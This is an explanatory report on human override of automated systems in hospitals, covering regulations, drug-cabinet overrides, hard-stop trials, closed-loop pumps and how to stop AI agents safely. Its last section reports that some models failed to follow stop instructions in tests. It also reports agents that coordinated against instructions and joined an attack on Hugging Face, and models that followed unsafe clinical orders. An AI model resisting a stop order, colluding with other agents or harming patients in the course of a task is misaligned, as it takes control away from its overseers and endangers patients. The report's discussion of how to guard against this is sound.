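The state reported 36% fewer deaths in the system's first month than in the same period a year earlier, and shorter waits. But it did not specify which deaths it had counted or adjust for how ill the patients were, and daily requests had risen from 2,500 to 4,500, so the two groups may have been quite different. At the July hearing, a prosecutor said that some indicators, including deaths among patients waiting for a bed, were not accessible, which makes the claimed improvement hard to check.

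Meanwhile, people bypassed the queue. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reported that the city of Juiz de Fora sued the state on 9 June, and that the city's health secretary said more than 700 people had recently arrived outside the normal route. The state's lawyers declined to comment on the case. Arriving unannounced can help the patient who does it, but it leaves fewer beds for those still in the official queue. A court order that moves one patient forward also delays others, and the judge usually doesn't know who they are.

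### What the main rules require

The HIPAA Security Rule, the US federal regulation on electronic health information, requires hospitals to have a procedure for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". Break-glass access to a health record is one way to comply. The rule also requires a plan for operating in emergency mode, but the plan's stated purpose is to protect the security of health information. A hospital could meet both duties without a plan for a pump that stops or a drug cabinet that stays locked.

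In January 2025 the US health department published a proposed revision of the HIPAA Security Rule. Among many other security measures, it would require written procedures for restoring certain critical systems and data within 72 hours. The proposal is not binding unless the department adopts a final version. Even then, a 72-hour target for restoring systems would not help a nurse who has ten minutes to intervene.

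The EU's AI Act comes closer to a right of override. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a European hospital used AI to rank emergency patients, somebody would need the technical means and the permission to change a patient's rank. The Act doesn't require that person to be at the bedside, so they could be in a distant office.

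These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The second group included many medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

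The Act also leaves out much of the automation that hospitals already have. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so a scheduled virus scan, a simple failover trigger and most drug-cabinet interlocks fall outside the Act. Security software that uses machine learning may count as AI, but protecting a hospital's network is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

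Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines whether patients could use this to refuse automated medical decisions. Ordinary patients' rights don't include such a right. For example, a patient can refuse a procedure by a surgical robot, but that doesn't entitle them to a human decision or to treatment without AI. The AI Act's right to an explanation also excludes AI medical devices.

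Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which is hard to establish because a hospital can usually point to a human somewhere in the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a bed-priority score in an EU hospital might fall under Article 22 if doctors almost never changed it. But Article 22 protects the patient and gives the nurse no power to intervene. It is also of little use to a patient who is unconscious or doesn't know that software made the decision.

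In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. The 2018 versions require both parties to keep a hazard log, make a written case that the system is safe enough, and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A safety officer reviewing the order system at Spokane, for example, could have asked what happens to an order with an unmatched location.

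The clinical safety officer has influence mainly before a system goes live, and DCB0129 and DCB0160 don't require anyone to be on call to lift a block. The standards cover products for health and social care, so the maker of a general antivirus program has no duty under DCB0129. A hospital can still record "security software disconnects the monitor" as a hazard of its monitoring system under DCB0160, and it should, because nobody else is likely to.

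The table applies these rules to four autonomous actions. It is a rough reading, and a court or regulator could disagree with parts of it.

| Action | HIPAA Security Rule | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software isolates a patient monitor | Only as far as staff lose access to health data | Probably not | Probably not | Hospital only |
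| A standby health record takes over | Yes, through contingency planning | No, if the trigger is a fixed rule | No | Yes |
| A drug cabinet refuses a drug | Barely | No, if it follows fixed rules | Possibly | Yes |
| AI ranks emergency patients for treatment | Barely | Yes, from December 2027 | If the score effectively decides | Yes |

Isolation of a clinical device, the action that most needs a quick decision between a ward and a security team, has the weakest coverage.

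### Union contracts and US state laws

A union contract can give nurses a say before a hospital starts using a system. At UC Davis Health in California, the contract allowed the nurses' union to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders before a new device came into use. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used this provision in 2023 when the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs and sent alerts. She told Scientific American that nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to an alert and got few clear answers.

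The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The article doesn't connect this decision to the discussion, so the contract shouldn't get credit for it. A right to discuss a device also doesn't protect a nurse who ignores one of its alerts at night. To protect her, a contract would need something more specific, such as a promise that nobody will be disciplined for pausing an alert-driven order until a doctor has seen the patient.

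Recent state laws give human decisions more weight but often regulate someone other than the nurse. A California law in force since January 2025, SB 1120, bars health insurers' AI tools from acting to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision. The law would not have helped Hart because it applies to insurers reviewing requests for care.

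Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it creates. It adds no protection for clinicians who disagree with the software. An older Texas law protects nurses more by forbidding employers to punish a nurse for refusing to do something that would break nursing rules, if the nurse gives that reason at the time. The older law doesn't mention AI, so it should apply whether the order began with an alert or with a person. But it protects the refusal only if the problem was serious enough that following the order would break those rules, and the nurse has to judge that on the spot.

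### Who is liable?

A clinician can face blame for following the software and for overriding it. In a US malpractice case, the court generally asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that doctors are therefore safest when they follow standard care, whatever the AI recommends. Doctors may reject a recommendation that is better but unusual, because accepting it carries a legal risk.

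The Nevada case is awkward under this approach because the alert and the protocol agreed. Hart could have cited the protocol if he had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, but he would have had to justify departing from it if he had refused and she had died of untreated sepsis. He therefore had an incentive to give the fluids, even though he had information that the protocol did not take into account. A written exception for dialysis patients would have removed most of that pressure at almost no cost to the hospital.

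Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and may also be liable for poor training or unsafe procedures. Suing a vendor is often harder, since the patient has no contract with it and the vendor may argue that a trained professional should have caught the error. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier by treating software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers can be liable for defects in later updates that they control. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases.

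The outcome of many of these disputes is likely to depend on evidence. If a system doesn't record who tried to raise a score or release a device, a clinician who tried has only her word to show for it. A hospital that wants staff to override the system when necessary should log failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Does naming an overseer only shift the blame?

Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person similarly protects the technology's reputation, and perhaps its manufacturer. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies expect. He also warned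 that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable.

The objection has some force in Minas Gerais, where the state answered criticism of its software by pointing to the doctors who evaluate each case. If those doctors have nine minutes, can't see the patient and depend on data someone else entered, they may be approving most scores because they have no reason to question them. If a court later finds that a score was badly wrong, the regulating doctor's name would be on the decision.

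But leaving the role empty would be worse. In Wellington's January 2026 outage, staff had trouble because they did not know who was on call. A named person at least gives the ward somebody to ring. In Nevada, the argument ended as soon as a doctor with recognised authority stepped in. The objection is strongest where the overseer has only a title.

A hospital can test whether its overseers have real control by adding 100 fictional requests with deliberately wrong scores, marked in a way the doctors can't see so that they never take a real bed. This would be more informative than counting how often the overseers change the software's decisions, because a rate of 1% could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. The oversight would have some value if the doctors corrected 90 of the wrong scores, but very little if they corrected only ten.

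The same test works for isolation. A manager could ask a ward nurse to get a spare monitor released at 2 a.m. and record whom she calls, who refuses and who finally agrees. If nobody she can reach has permission to release it, the managers who divided the authority are at fault and should answer for the delay.

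## What happens when an override is too hard or too easy to use?

If an override is too hard to use, patients wait for care they need. If it is too easy, staff may use it out of habit, and the interlock no longer protects anyone. In a Philadelphia trial, software that blocked a dangerous drug combination changed far more orders than a pharmacist's phone call did, but it delayed treatment for four patients and an ethics board stopped the trial. In Nashville, a nurse looking for a sedative used a drug cabinet's override and took out a drug that paralyses the muscles, and the patient died.

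Making an override harder prevents some mistakes but delays some urgent care, and the balance depends on where staff use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses make 950 justified overrides of a cabinet each year and 50 mistaken ones. Requiring a second nurse to agree would catch 40 of the mistakes but delay each justified override by three minutes. On a ward where one justified override in 500 can't wait that long, the rule would endanger about two patients a year and is probably sensible. In a resuscitation area where one in 20 can't wait, it would endanger about 48 and is probably too dangerous to use.

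### A near hard stop in Philadelphia

Hospitals use hard stops because prescribers ignore so many ordinary warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a research review, cites a finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a stronger intervention. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues began the trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in August 2006. It concerned warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

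The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly doctors in training, to two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered one of these drugs for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order. In the control group, the order went through and, as was already the hospital's practice, a pharmacist phoned to warn about bleeding.

Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it by a deliberately inconvenient route. They could phone the pharmacist, or they could override the block themselves by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did only seven times.

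The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group that received them, and on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when the alert would have appeared in the control group. The effect weakened after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

The ethics board stopped the trial about six months in because of four patients in the first group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert.

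The success measure favours the block because it counted giving up on a drug as a success even when the patient needed it. Some of the four delays could therefore be among the 111 successes. The wording of the message may also have contributed to the delays. It told clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic to phone the pharmacy, but it told those ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic. A doctor whose patient needed both might not have realised that the pharmacist could also release the warfarin.

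Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, and the block delayed treatment for four of them, or about one in 13. Suppose it spared 25 patients the combination, and the combination would have caused a serious bleed in one patient in 50 (both numbers are invented). The block would then have prevented half a bleed on average and delayed treatment for four patients. But a serious bleed can be fatal, and these delays seem to have done no lasting damage, so even with these numbers it would be unclear whether the block did more good than harm.

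Hard stops often change care. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research on them. TechTarget, a trade news site, reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured changes in care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Four studies compared hard stops with less intrusive alerts, and three of them favoured hard stops. But researchers found the Philadelphia delays only because they checked for them every month, and a hospital that counted only blocked orders would have judged the alert a clear success.

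### Taking a drug before the pharmacist has checked it

In the frozen-cabinet case, the downtime bypass was too hard to use because the drawers had no labels. The usual override on a working dispensing cabinet takes a few seconds, and it lets a nurse remove certain drugs before a pharmacist has approved the order.

Many of these overrides may save no time. AHRQ PSNet's *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (2022), from a US government patient-safety site, summarises a study by Paterson, Manning, Schmidt and colleagues in one children's emergency department. Nurses made 445 override removals between October and December 2019, and the researchers analysed 99 of them. Nurses typically removed the drug from the cabinet about four minutes after the doctor entered the order. Pharmacists also took a median of four minutes to approve the order, and the patient got the drug after eight. The researchers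 concluded that many of the overrides were avoidable.

That is plausible for the typical case, but the comparison probably overstates how many nurses could have waited. Suppose a nurse takes out a drug at minute 4, spends four minutes preparing it and gives it at minute 8, while the pharmacist approves the order at minute 7. By the study's reasoning, the override saved no time because approval came before the dose. But if the nurse had waited for approval before opening the drawer, the child would have got the drug at minute 11. The nurse also can't tell at minute 4 whether approval will take ten more seconds or ten more minutes.

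Skipping pharmacist review also carries risks. In another children's emergency department, 71% of the 46,185 orders placed in a year bypassed this review, and 676 of those were for doses well outside the standard range.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects incident reports, analysed 583 reported events involving overrides in 2013 and 2014. About three-quarters involved dispensing cabinets. More than 75% of the events reached a patient, but only two caused harm. Some incidents may have gone unreported, so the true number could be higher.

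Fewer than a quarter of the Pennsylvania reports came from intensive care and emergency departments, where urgent need is most common. Ordinary medical and surgical wards reported the most. This suggests that many of the errors happen where a nurse could have waited, though it doesn't prove that overrides are riskier on those wards, since they have more beds.

### The death in Nashville

The main record of the Nashville case is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report on Vanderbilt University Medical Center that includes the hospital's response. The patient, a 75-year-old woman, had been admitted with bleeding in the brain and was improving. On 26 December 2017 she was due for a scan and asked for something to calm her because she was afraid of enclosed spaces. A doctor ordered midazolam, a sedative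 that staff often called by its brand name, Versed.

The order went into the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. The nurse who went to fetch the drug was talking at the cabinet to a colleague she was training. She said she could not find Versed in the patient's list. At 2:59 p.m. she chose the override, typed "VE" and picked the first drug that appeared. The cabinet searched by generic name, so the drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

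The nurse gave the injection in the radiology department and left. Radiology staff could see the patient on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A porter found her unresponsive, and the hospital put out an emergency call at 3:29 p.m. Staff restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning, after doctors withdrew life support.

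The override was unnecessary because the approved sedative had been available for ten minutes, presumably listed as midazolam. The nurse also continued despite several warnings. The cabinet displayed messages that the drug was not on the patient's list and that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap had a warning about a paralysing agent, and the drug was a powder that needed mixing, whereas Versed is a liquid.

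But the on-screen warnings were about overriding in general, so a nurse who sees them whenever she overrides for a harmless drug has little reason to read them. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* points out that the hospital had no specific precautions for removing a paralysing drug by override. Radiology also did not yet have a barcode scanner, which could have caught the wrong vial at the bedside.

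In March 2018 the hospital took vecuronium off the list of drugs that nurses could remove by override. It no longer used vecuronium for emergency breathing tubes, so blocking these overrides did little harm. It kept rocuronium, a faster paralysing drug, on the list because emergency teams use it when inserting a breathing tube, and the hospital judged a delay there more dangerous than a mistake.

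The hospital made more changes in November, after the inspectors' visit. Nurses now had to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug, and they saw a warning that the patient must be on a ventilator. The hospital also shrink-wrapped the vials, required two nurses to check the drug before giving it, and began reviewing overrides for these drugs every month.

Stolte, Siwy and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of an Academic Medical Center's Corrective Action Plan*, rated each measure in the plan by how effective that type of measure usually is. They put 76% of the measures in the weakest category and only 8% in the strongest, and argued that the plan relied too heavily on people doing the right thing. The criticism is fair, but counting measures this way gives a training module the same weight as a change to the cabinet. Taking vecuronium off the override list was only one measure, but it would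 have stopped this nurse from removing the drug.

The nurse told the medical team about her mistake as soon as a colleague showed her the vial, and she filed an incident report that afternoon. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Other nurses who make a mistake with an override may decide it is safer to say nothing, and their hospitals would then lose the reports they need to find badly designed overrides.

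### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals usually limit which records each staff member can open, for example to those of patients on their own ward. With break-glass access, staff can open any other record by giving a reason, and the system logs the access for later review.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the use of an access route meant for exceptions in Norway. In one month, staff used it to open about 54% of roughly 99,000 patients' records, and about 43% of some 12,000 users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that its use was far too common to count as an exception.

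Later review was also impractical, because the log was huge and most entries had no reason or an uninformative one. Even if staff had opened each of those records only once, one month of logs would have contained about 53,000 entries to check. At a minute each, that is almost 900 hours, or a month's full-time work for nearly six reviewers. A staff member reading a neighbour's record out of curiosity would have been very hard to find among so many legitimate uses.

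The normal access rules seem to have been too narrow for how patients move between departments, so making exceptional access harder would have slowed a lot of ordinary care. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the informative reasons to identify the access staff regularly needed and adding it to the normal rules. For example, if surgeons keep opening the records of patients due for surgery the following week, the system can grant that access when somebody books the operation.

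These logs are twenty years old, and newer systems may give staff access that better fits their work. Still, the study shows why a hospital should count how often staff use an emergency route before relying on a review of each use.

An easy override is more defensible for records than for drugs. Wrongly opening a record is a serious violation of the patient's privacy, but it rarely causes immediate physical harm. A doctor who can't see that an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin could kill them by giving it. It therefore makes sense to give staff access immediately and review it afterwards, as long as overrides are rare enough for someone to check them.

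### How a closed-loop device hands control back

A closed-loop device adjusts treatment using its own measurements. For example, an automated insulin pump reads the patient's blood sugar every few minutes and changes the dose. If the sensor falls off, the pump has no new readings to base the next dose on, and a person or a backup system has to take over.

In 2023 the FDA published nonbinding guidance for manufacturers of these devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. An international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers how manufacturers develop the controllers. Both refer to a fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment reliably.

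In fallback, a device might stop the treatment, continue it at a fixed rate or return to a preset dose. Many automated insulin pumps return to a preset dose when they lose the sensor's signal. The device then has to sound an alarm, show that automatic control has ended and let a person set the treatment by hand.

A nurse may have to take over manually while the patient is getting worse, because the device is most likely to stop running automatically when its readings are unusual. A display of the last hour's readings and doses would help the nurse more than an alarm alone.

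### An opioid pump that loses its network

This example uses invented settings. After surgery, a patient has a pump that infuses morphine at 1 mg an hour and gives an extra 1 mg when the patient presses a button. Morphine can slow breathing and eventually stop it. A sensor sends the patient's breathing rate over the hospital network, and the pump stops if the rate falls below eight breaths a minute. One night the network connection drops.

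The pump should stop the infusion, because continuing by mistake is much more dangerous than stopping by mistake. If the patient stops breathing while the infusion continues, brain damage can begin within minutes, whereas after an unnecessary stop the pain returns gradually and a nurse has time to deal with it.

The pump should not stop as soon as the connection drops, because many network faults last only seconds and stopping for each one would leave patients in pain. In two minutes, the steady infusion delivers about 0.03 mg, one-thirtieth of a button dose, so the pump can block the button immediately, continue the infusion for two minutes, and then stop and sound the alarm.

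A pump that needs repeated permission from the sensor to keep running is safer than one that waits for a "stop" command, which couldn't arrive over a dead network. The sensor sends permission every few seconds, and each permission lasts two minutes. If a cable breaks, the sensor fails or security software isolates it, no new permission arrives, so the last one runs out and the pump stops.

After the pump stops, the morphine already in the patient's body can keep slowing their breathing for some time. The alarm therefore has to sound at the pump, because a network message might not get through. It should indicate that the infusion has stopped and the breathing monitor is disconnected, so that the nurse counts the patient's breaths first.

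The nurse should then be able to restart the infusion by hand at a fixed rate, as long as someone stays with the patient or a separate monitor tracks the patient's breathing. The pump could require her to renew the override every 30 minutes and enter the breathing rate each time. A busy nurse could make up the number, but entering one would at least remind her what to check.

When the network comes back after a longer fault, the pump should require confirmation before resuming automatic control. By then the nurse may have given the patient a morphine injection, and the pump would add to that dose if it restarted by itself.

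The right fallback when a pump loses its connection depends on the drug and sometimes on the patient. A patient who needs norepinephrine could die if the pump stopped, so the pump should continue at the last safe rate and sound the alarm. For someone who is dying and in severe pain, the care team might reasonably want the morphine to continue. Staff should make that choice when they set up the pump, because they may not be in the room when the connection drops.

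### Which safeguards are worth the delay?

The table compares ways to make an override harder to misuse. The delays are rough guesses, and the fourth column is a judgment of whether each safeguard would have stopped the removal or injection of vecuronium in Nashville.

| Safeguard | Delay for each use | Misuse it might prevent | Nashville? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a reason | Seconds | Casual use | Probably not | Discouraging |
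| Get a second person's agreement | A minute if a colleague is nearby, much longer if not | Mistakes that a fresh pair of eyes would catch | Probably, if the second nurse read the label | One trial of a similar block in prescribing; untested at cabinets |
| Time limit | None at first, then seconds for each renewal | An override left on after the emergency | No | Untested |
| Later review | None | Repeated misuse | No | Common practice; effect untested |
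| Type more of the drug's name | Seconds | Picking the wrong drug from a list | Yes | In use; effect on errors untested |

Requiring a reason is easy but seems to have little effect by itself. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which the prescriber had to answer before continuing. Prescribers dropped the order after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary ones. The Norwegian logs also suggest that people will type anything, or nothing, to get past the box. The Nashville nurse could have typed "patient anxious before scan", which was true and would not have revealed that she had the wrong drug.

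A second person can catch that kind of mistake, but only by checking independently. If the first nurse holds up a vial and says "Versed, one milligram", a colleague may simply agree. The second nurse should read the label aloud before hearing what the drug is supposed to be. At night there may be no second nurse nearby, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. The hospital has to watch how often staff use it.

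A time limit suits an override that stays in force, such as a disabled interlock or a pump running without its breathing sensor. It doesn't help with a single act like opening a drawer. The main danger is that the override expires during an emergency, so the system should warn the user beforehand and make renewal quick.

Later review is the only one of these safeguards that never slows urgent care, but it comes too late to help the first patient harmed. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, already requires them to review whether overrides were appropriate, according to Drug Topics. Review works better when the log is short enough to read and reviewers ask why staff needed the override. If one ward overrides ten times as often as a similar ward, its pharmacist approvals may be slow. If so, speeding them up would do more good than reprimanding nurses.

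Requiring staff to type more of a drug's name seems to offer the best balance of safety and effort at a dispensing cabinet. ECRI's *Successful Implementation of a Five-Character Override in Automatic Dispensing Cabinets* notes that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, recommends entering the first five characters. Someone who types "VERSE", for example, can't get vecuronium. But a nurse who can't spell a drug's name under pressure may be delayed when time is short. American Nurse reports that one hospital system held focus groups before making the change, and nurses thought that good preparation would reduce any delays. The system also found that the recovery room, the emergency department and the special procedures unit used overrides most, so those are the places to time nurses using the new search before relying on it.

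## Can an AI agent working in a hospital be stopped safely?

A hospital can stop an AI agent safely if it can deal with the work the agent leaves behind. Halting the software prevents new actions but doesn't restore a cancelled scan or recall an order that has reached the laboratory. If staff depend on the agent, they also need another way to do its job. Most hospital agents seem to do administrative work, where a badly handled stop usually wastes time, though it can also delay someone's treatment.

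### What hospital agents do

Executives told Becker's Hospital Review that their agents worked mainly in administration and IT support. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital group based in Salt Lake City, an agent sorts every IT help-desk ticket and sends it to a team. It had handled more than 150,000 tickets in five months. Other agents there answer employees' questions and cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments.

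The executives were more cautious about clinical work. One at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said high-stakes clinical uses were "still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, used agents for follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery, but had not extended them beyond the departments that tried them. The executives were describing their own projects, and none described an agent that responds to security alerts.

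For cyber defense, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first. These often involve advising a person instead of changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. In a hospital, an agent might draft a warning to the ward about a suspect monitor rather than disconnect it. The NCSC's Dave Chismon also said that researchers still need ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

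Administrative agents can affect patients too. At Spokane, a technician's help-desk ticket led to the discovery of thousands of lost orders. An agent that gave the ticket a low priority could have delayed the discovery.

### Why stopping takes several steps

An agent consists of an AI model, which chooses what to do, and software called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and other programs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use those connections. In tests, some models have failed to follow stop instructions, although the tests did not measure how agents behave in hospitals. A hospital therefore needs to be able to stop an agent without the model's cooperation.

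Even an agent that stops at once leaves unfinished work in other systems. In a hypothetical example, a hospital asks an agent to shorten the waiting list for scans by rearranging 40 appointments. After an hour, it has moved 24 of them and sent 12 orders for blood tests that patients need before their scans. The laboratory has accepted eight, and the other four are waiting in the interface. The agent has also scheduled text messages to patients for 6 p.m. and asked a second agent to rebook their transport. A doctor then notices that the first agent has moved a scan for a patient with suspected cancer from tomorrow to three weeks' time, and tells it to stop.

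| Step | What staff do | What could happen if they skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | Stop the agent from choosing new actions | It moves the other 16 appointments |
| Revoke its credentials | Withdraw the passwords, keys and open sessions that give it access | A program it started keeps changing the schedule |
| Cancel queued actions | Hold the four waiting orders and the text messages, then cancel the wrong ones | Patients receive the wrong dates at 6 p.m. |
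| Stop agents it delegated to | Halt the transport agent and hold its bookings | Cars arrive on the wrong days |
| Check and repair | Review everything the agents have already changed | The patient with suspected cancer still waits three weeks |

The first four steps do not help the patient whose scan prompted the doctor to intervene, so the doctor should phone radiology about that patient immediately while the IT department works through the rest.

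Checking what the agent did also takes much longer than stopping it. At five minutes per change, staff need three hours to check the 36 changes the agent makes to appointments and orders in one hour. If the hospital limited the agent to 12 changes an hour, staff could check each hour of its work in one hour, but the agent would take three times as long to finish. The slower pace is probably worthwhile for routine appointments.

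Some changes are hard to reverse. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the UK accountancy body ICAEW, advises that people must be able to stop an agent and reverse its actions as soon as something looks wrong. Reversal may be simple for a file with a backup copy. But if an agent has taken patients out of their scan slots and the hospital has already given five of those slots to other patients, putting everyone back would displace those five.

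The timing of the halt also matters. Suppose the agent cancels each old appointment before it books the new one. If the doctor orders it to stop between the two actions, the patient has no appointment, and nobody may notice until the patient calls. The scheduling system can prevent this by treating the cancellation and the booking as a single change, so that either both happen or neither does.

An opinion article in Gulf News warns that restarting an agent before staff have finished these checks could let problems continue. In the scan example, the agent might find the urgent appointment back in its original slot and move it again, because its instructions haven't changed. It might also repeat the blood tests if it has no record of ordering them. Somebody has to correct the instructions and give the agent an up-to-date list before it restarts.

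### The NCSC's advice

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. It plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials it needs for its task, short-lived where possible. For higher-risk work, named people should be responsible for the agent, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene.

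A separate identity makes several steps in the scan example easier. If the agent shared an account with the laboratory interface, revoking that account could cut off every ward's results. If the agent has its own account, IT staff can remove it alone and search for everything it changed. If its credentials expire after 15 minutes, the hospital can also cut off its access within that time by not renewing them, even if nobody can reach the agent itself. But cutting off access doesn't cancel the eight blood tests, because the laboratory has already accepted those orders.

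The NCSC also says that organisations must be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its link to the computers that run the model. Many agents use a model on a vendor's servers, so blocking that connection could stop all of them without anyone finding each one. It would also stop agents that were working properly, so it is a poor first response to a single misplaced scan.

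Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports another recommendation, that outside organisations should be able to tell easily whose agent is contacting their systems. Labelling an agent's messages would also help inside a hospital, because a laboratory technician who saw "sent by scheduling agent" on an odd order would know whom to ask.

Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026) reports that the first decision in the NCSC's advice is how much autonomy an agent needs. If the scheduling agent only suggested new times, a clerk could reject the bad ones before they affected anyone. But the clerk would have to read 40 suggestions and might approve the last 20 without much thought.

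*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), earlier guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate that the NCSC helped to write, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access. A hospital could follow this by letting the scheduling agent move only routine scans. That would have protected the patient with suspected cancer, as long as somebody had marked the scan as urgent.

### Stand-down drills

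Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations give agents no access to their systems until a "stand-down drill" has shown that the agents stop when told to. The drill checks that an agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. It has to include agents working as a team.

The article supports this with an incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI's research agents. About 1,200 agents communicated with each other when they were supposed to work separately, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Those agents had reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about a hospital's scheduling software. The case for testing agents together is still strong, because in the scan example, a drill that monitored only the scheduling agent would not reveal that the transport agent was still booking cars.

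A hospital could practice stopping the agent on a copy of its scheduling system filled with fictional patients. A staff member would order the stop at a random moment, and observers would count any changes the agent made afterward and time how long it took to find and repair the earlier ones. One successful drill is weak evidence, because an agent that fails to stop one time in 20 would still pass 20 drills in a row about 36% of the time. The hospital should repeat the drill, especially after the vendor changes the model, and keep a separate way to cut off the agent's access.

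The drill should also continue after the agent has stopped. If staff then do its work by hand for a morning, the hospital learns whether they know how and whether there are enough of them.

According to Gulf News, OpenAI says it should pause the relevant activity after its most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This prevents an agent from running all night because someone misses a page. But in 30 minutes the scheduling agent would make 18 more changes, which would take another hour and a half to check. A hospital could pause that agent immediately, since rearranging routine scans can wait half an hour. For an agent doing more urgent work, an automatic pause is safe only if a person is ready to take over.

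### When the order is wrong

A person's order can also be wrong. A study led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how 20 AI models responded to unsafe clinical instructions. It appeared online in *Communications Medicine* on 26 September 2026. According to Market Business News, the study used 601 prepared cases. Of these, 501 were variations on 50 invented templates, and 100 came from a database of real patient records.

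UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* describes an instruction to reduce workload by skipping recommended follow-up blood tests. The researchers sometimes presented such requests as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model then chose one of four actions, including following the instruction, keeping the tests and asking a clinician for help.

Without a safety reminder, the models made a potentially harmful choice in 16.6% of responses. A brief reminder encouraging them to check or escalate unsafe requests cut that rate by about two-fifths, to 10.1%. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models.

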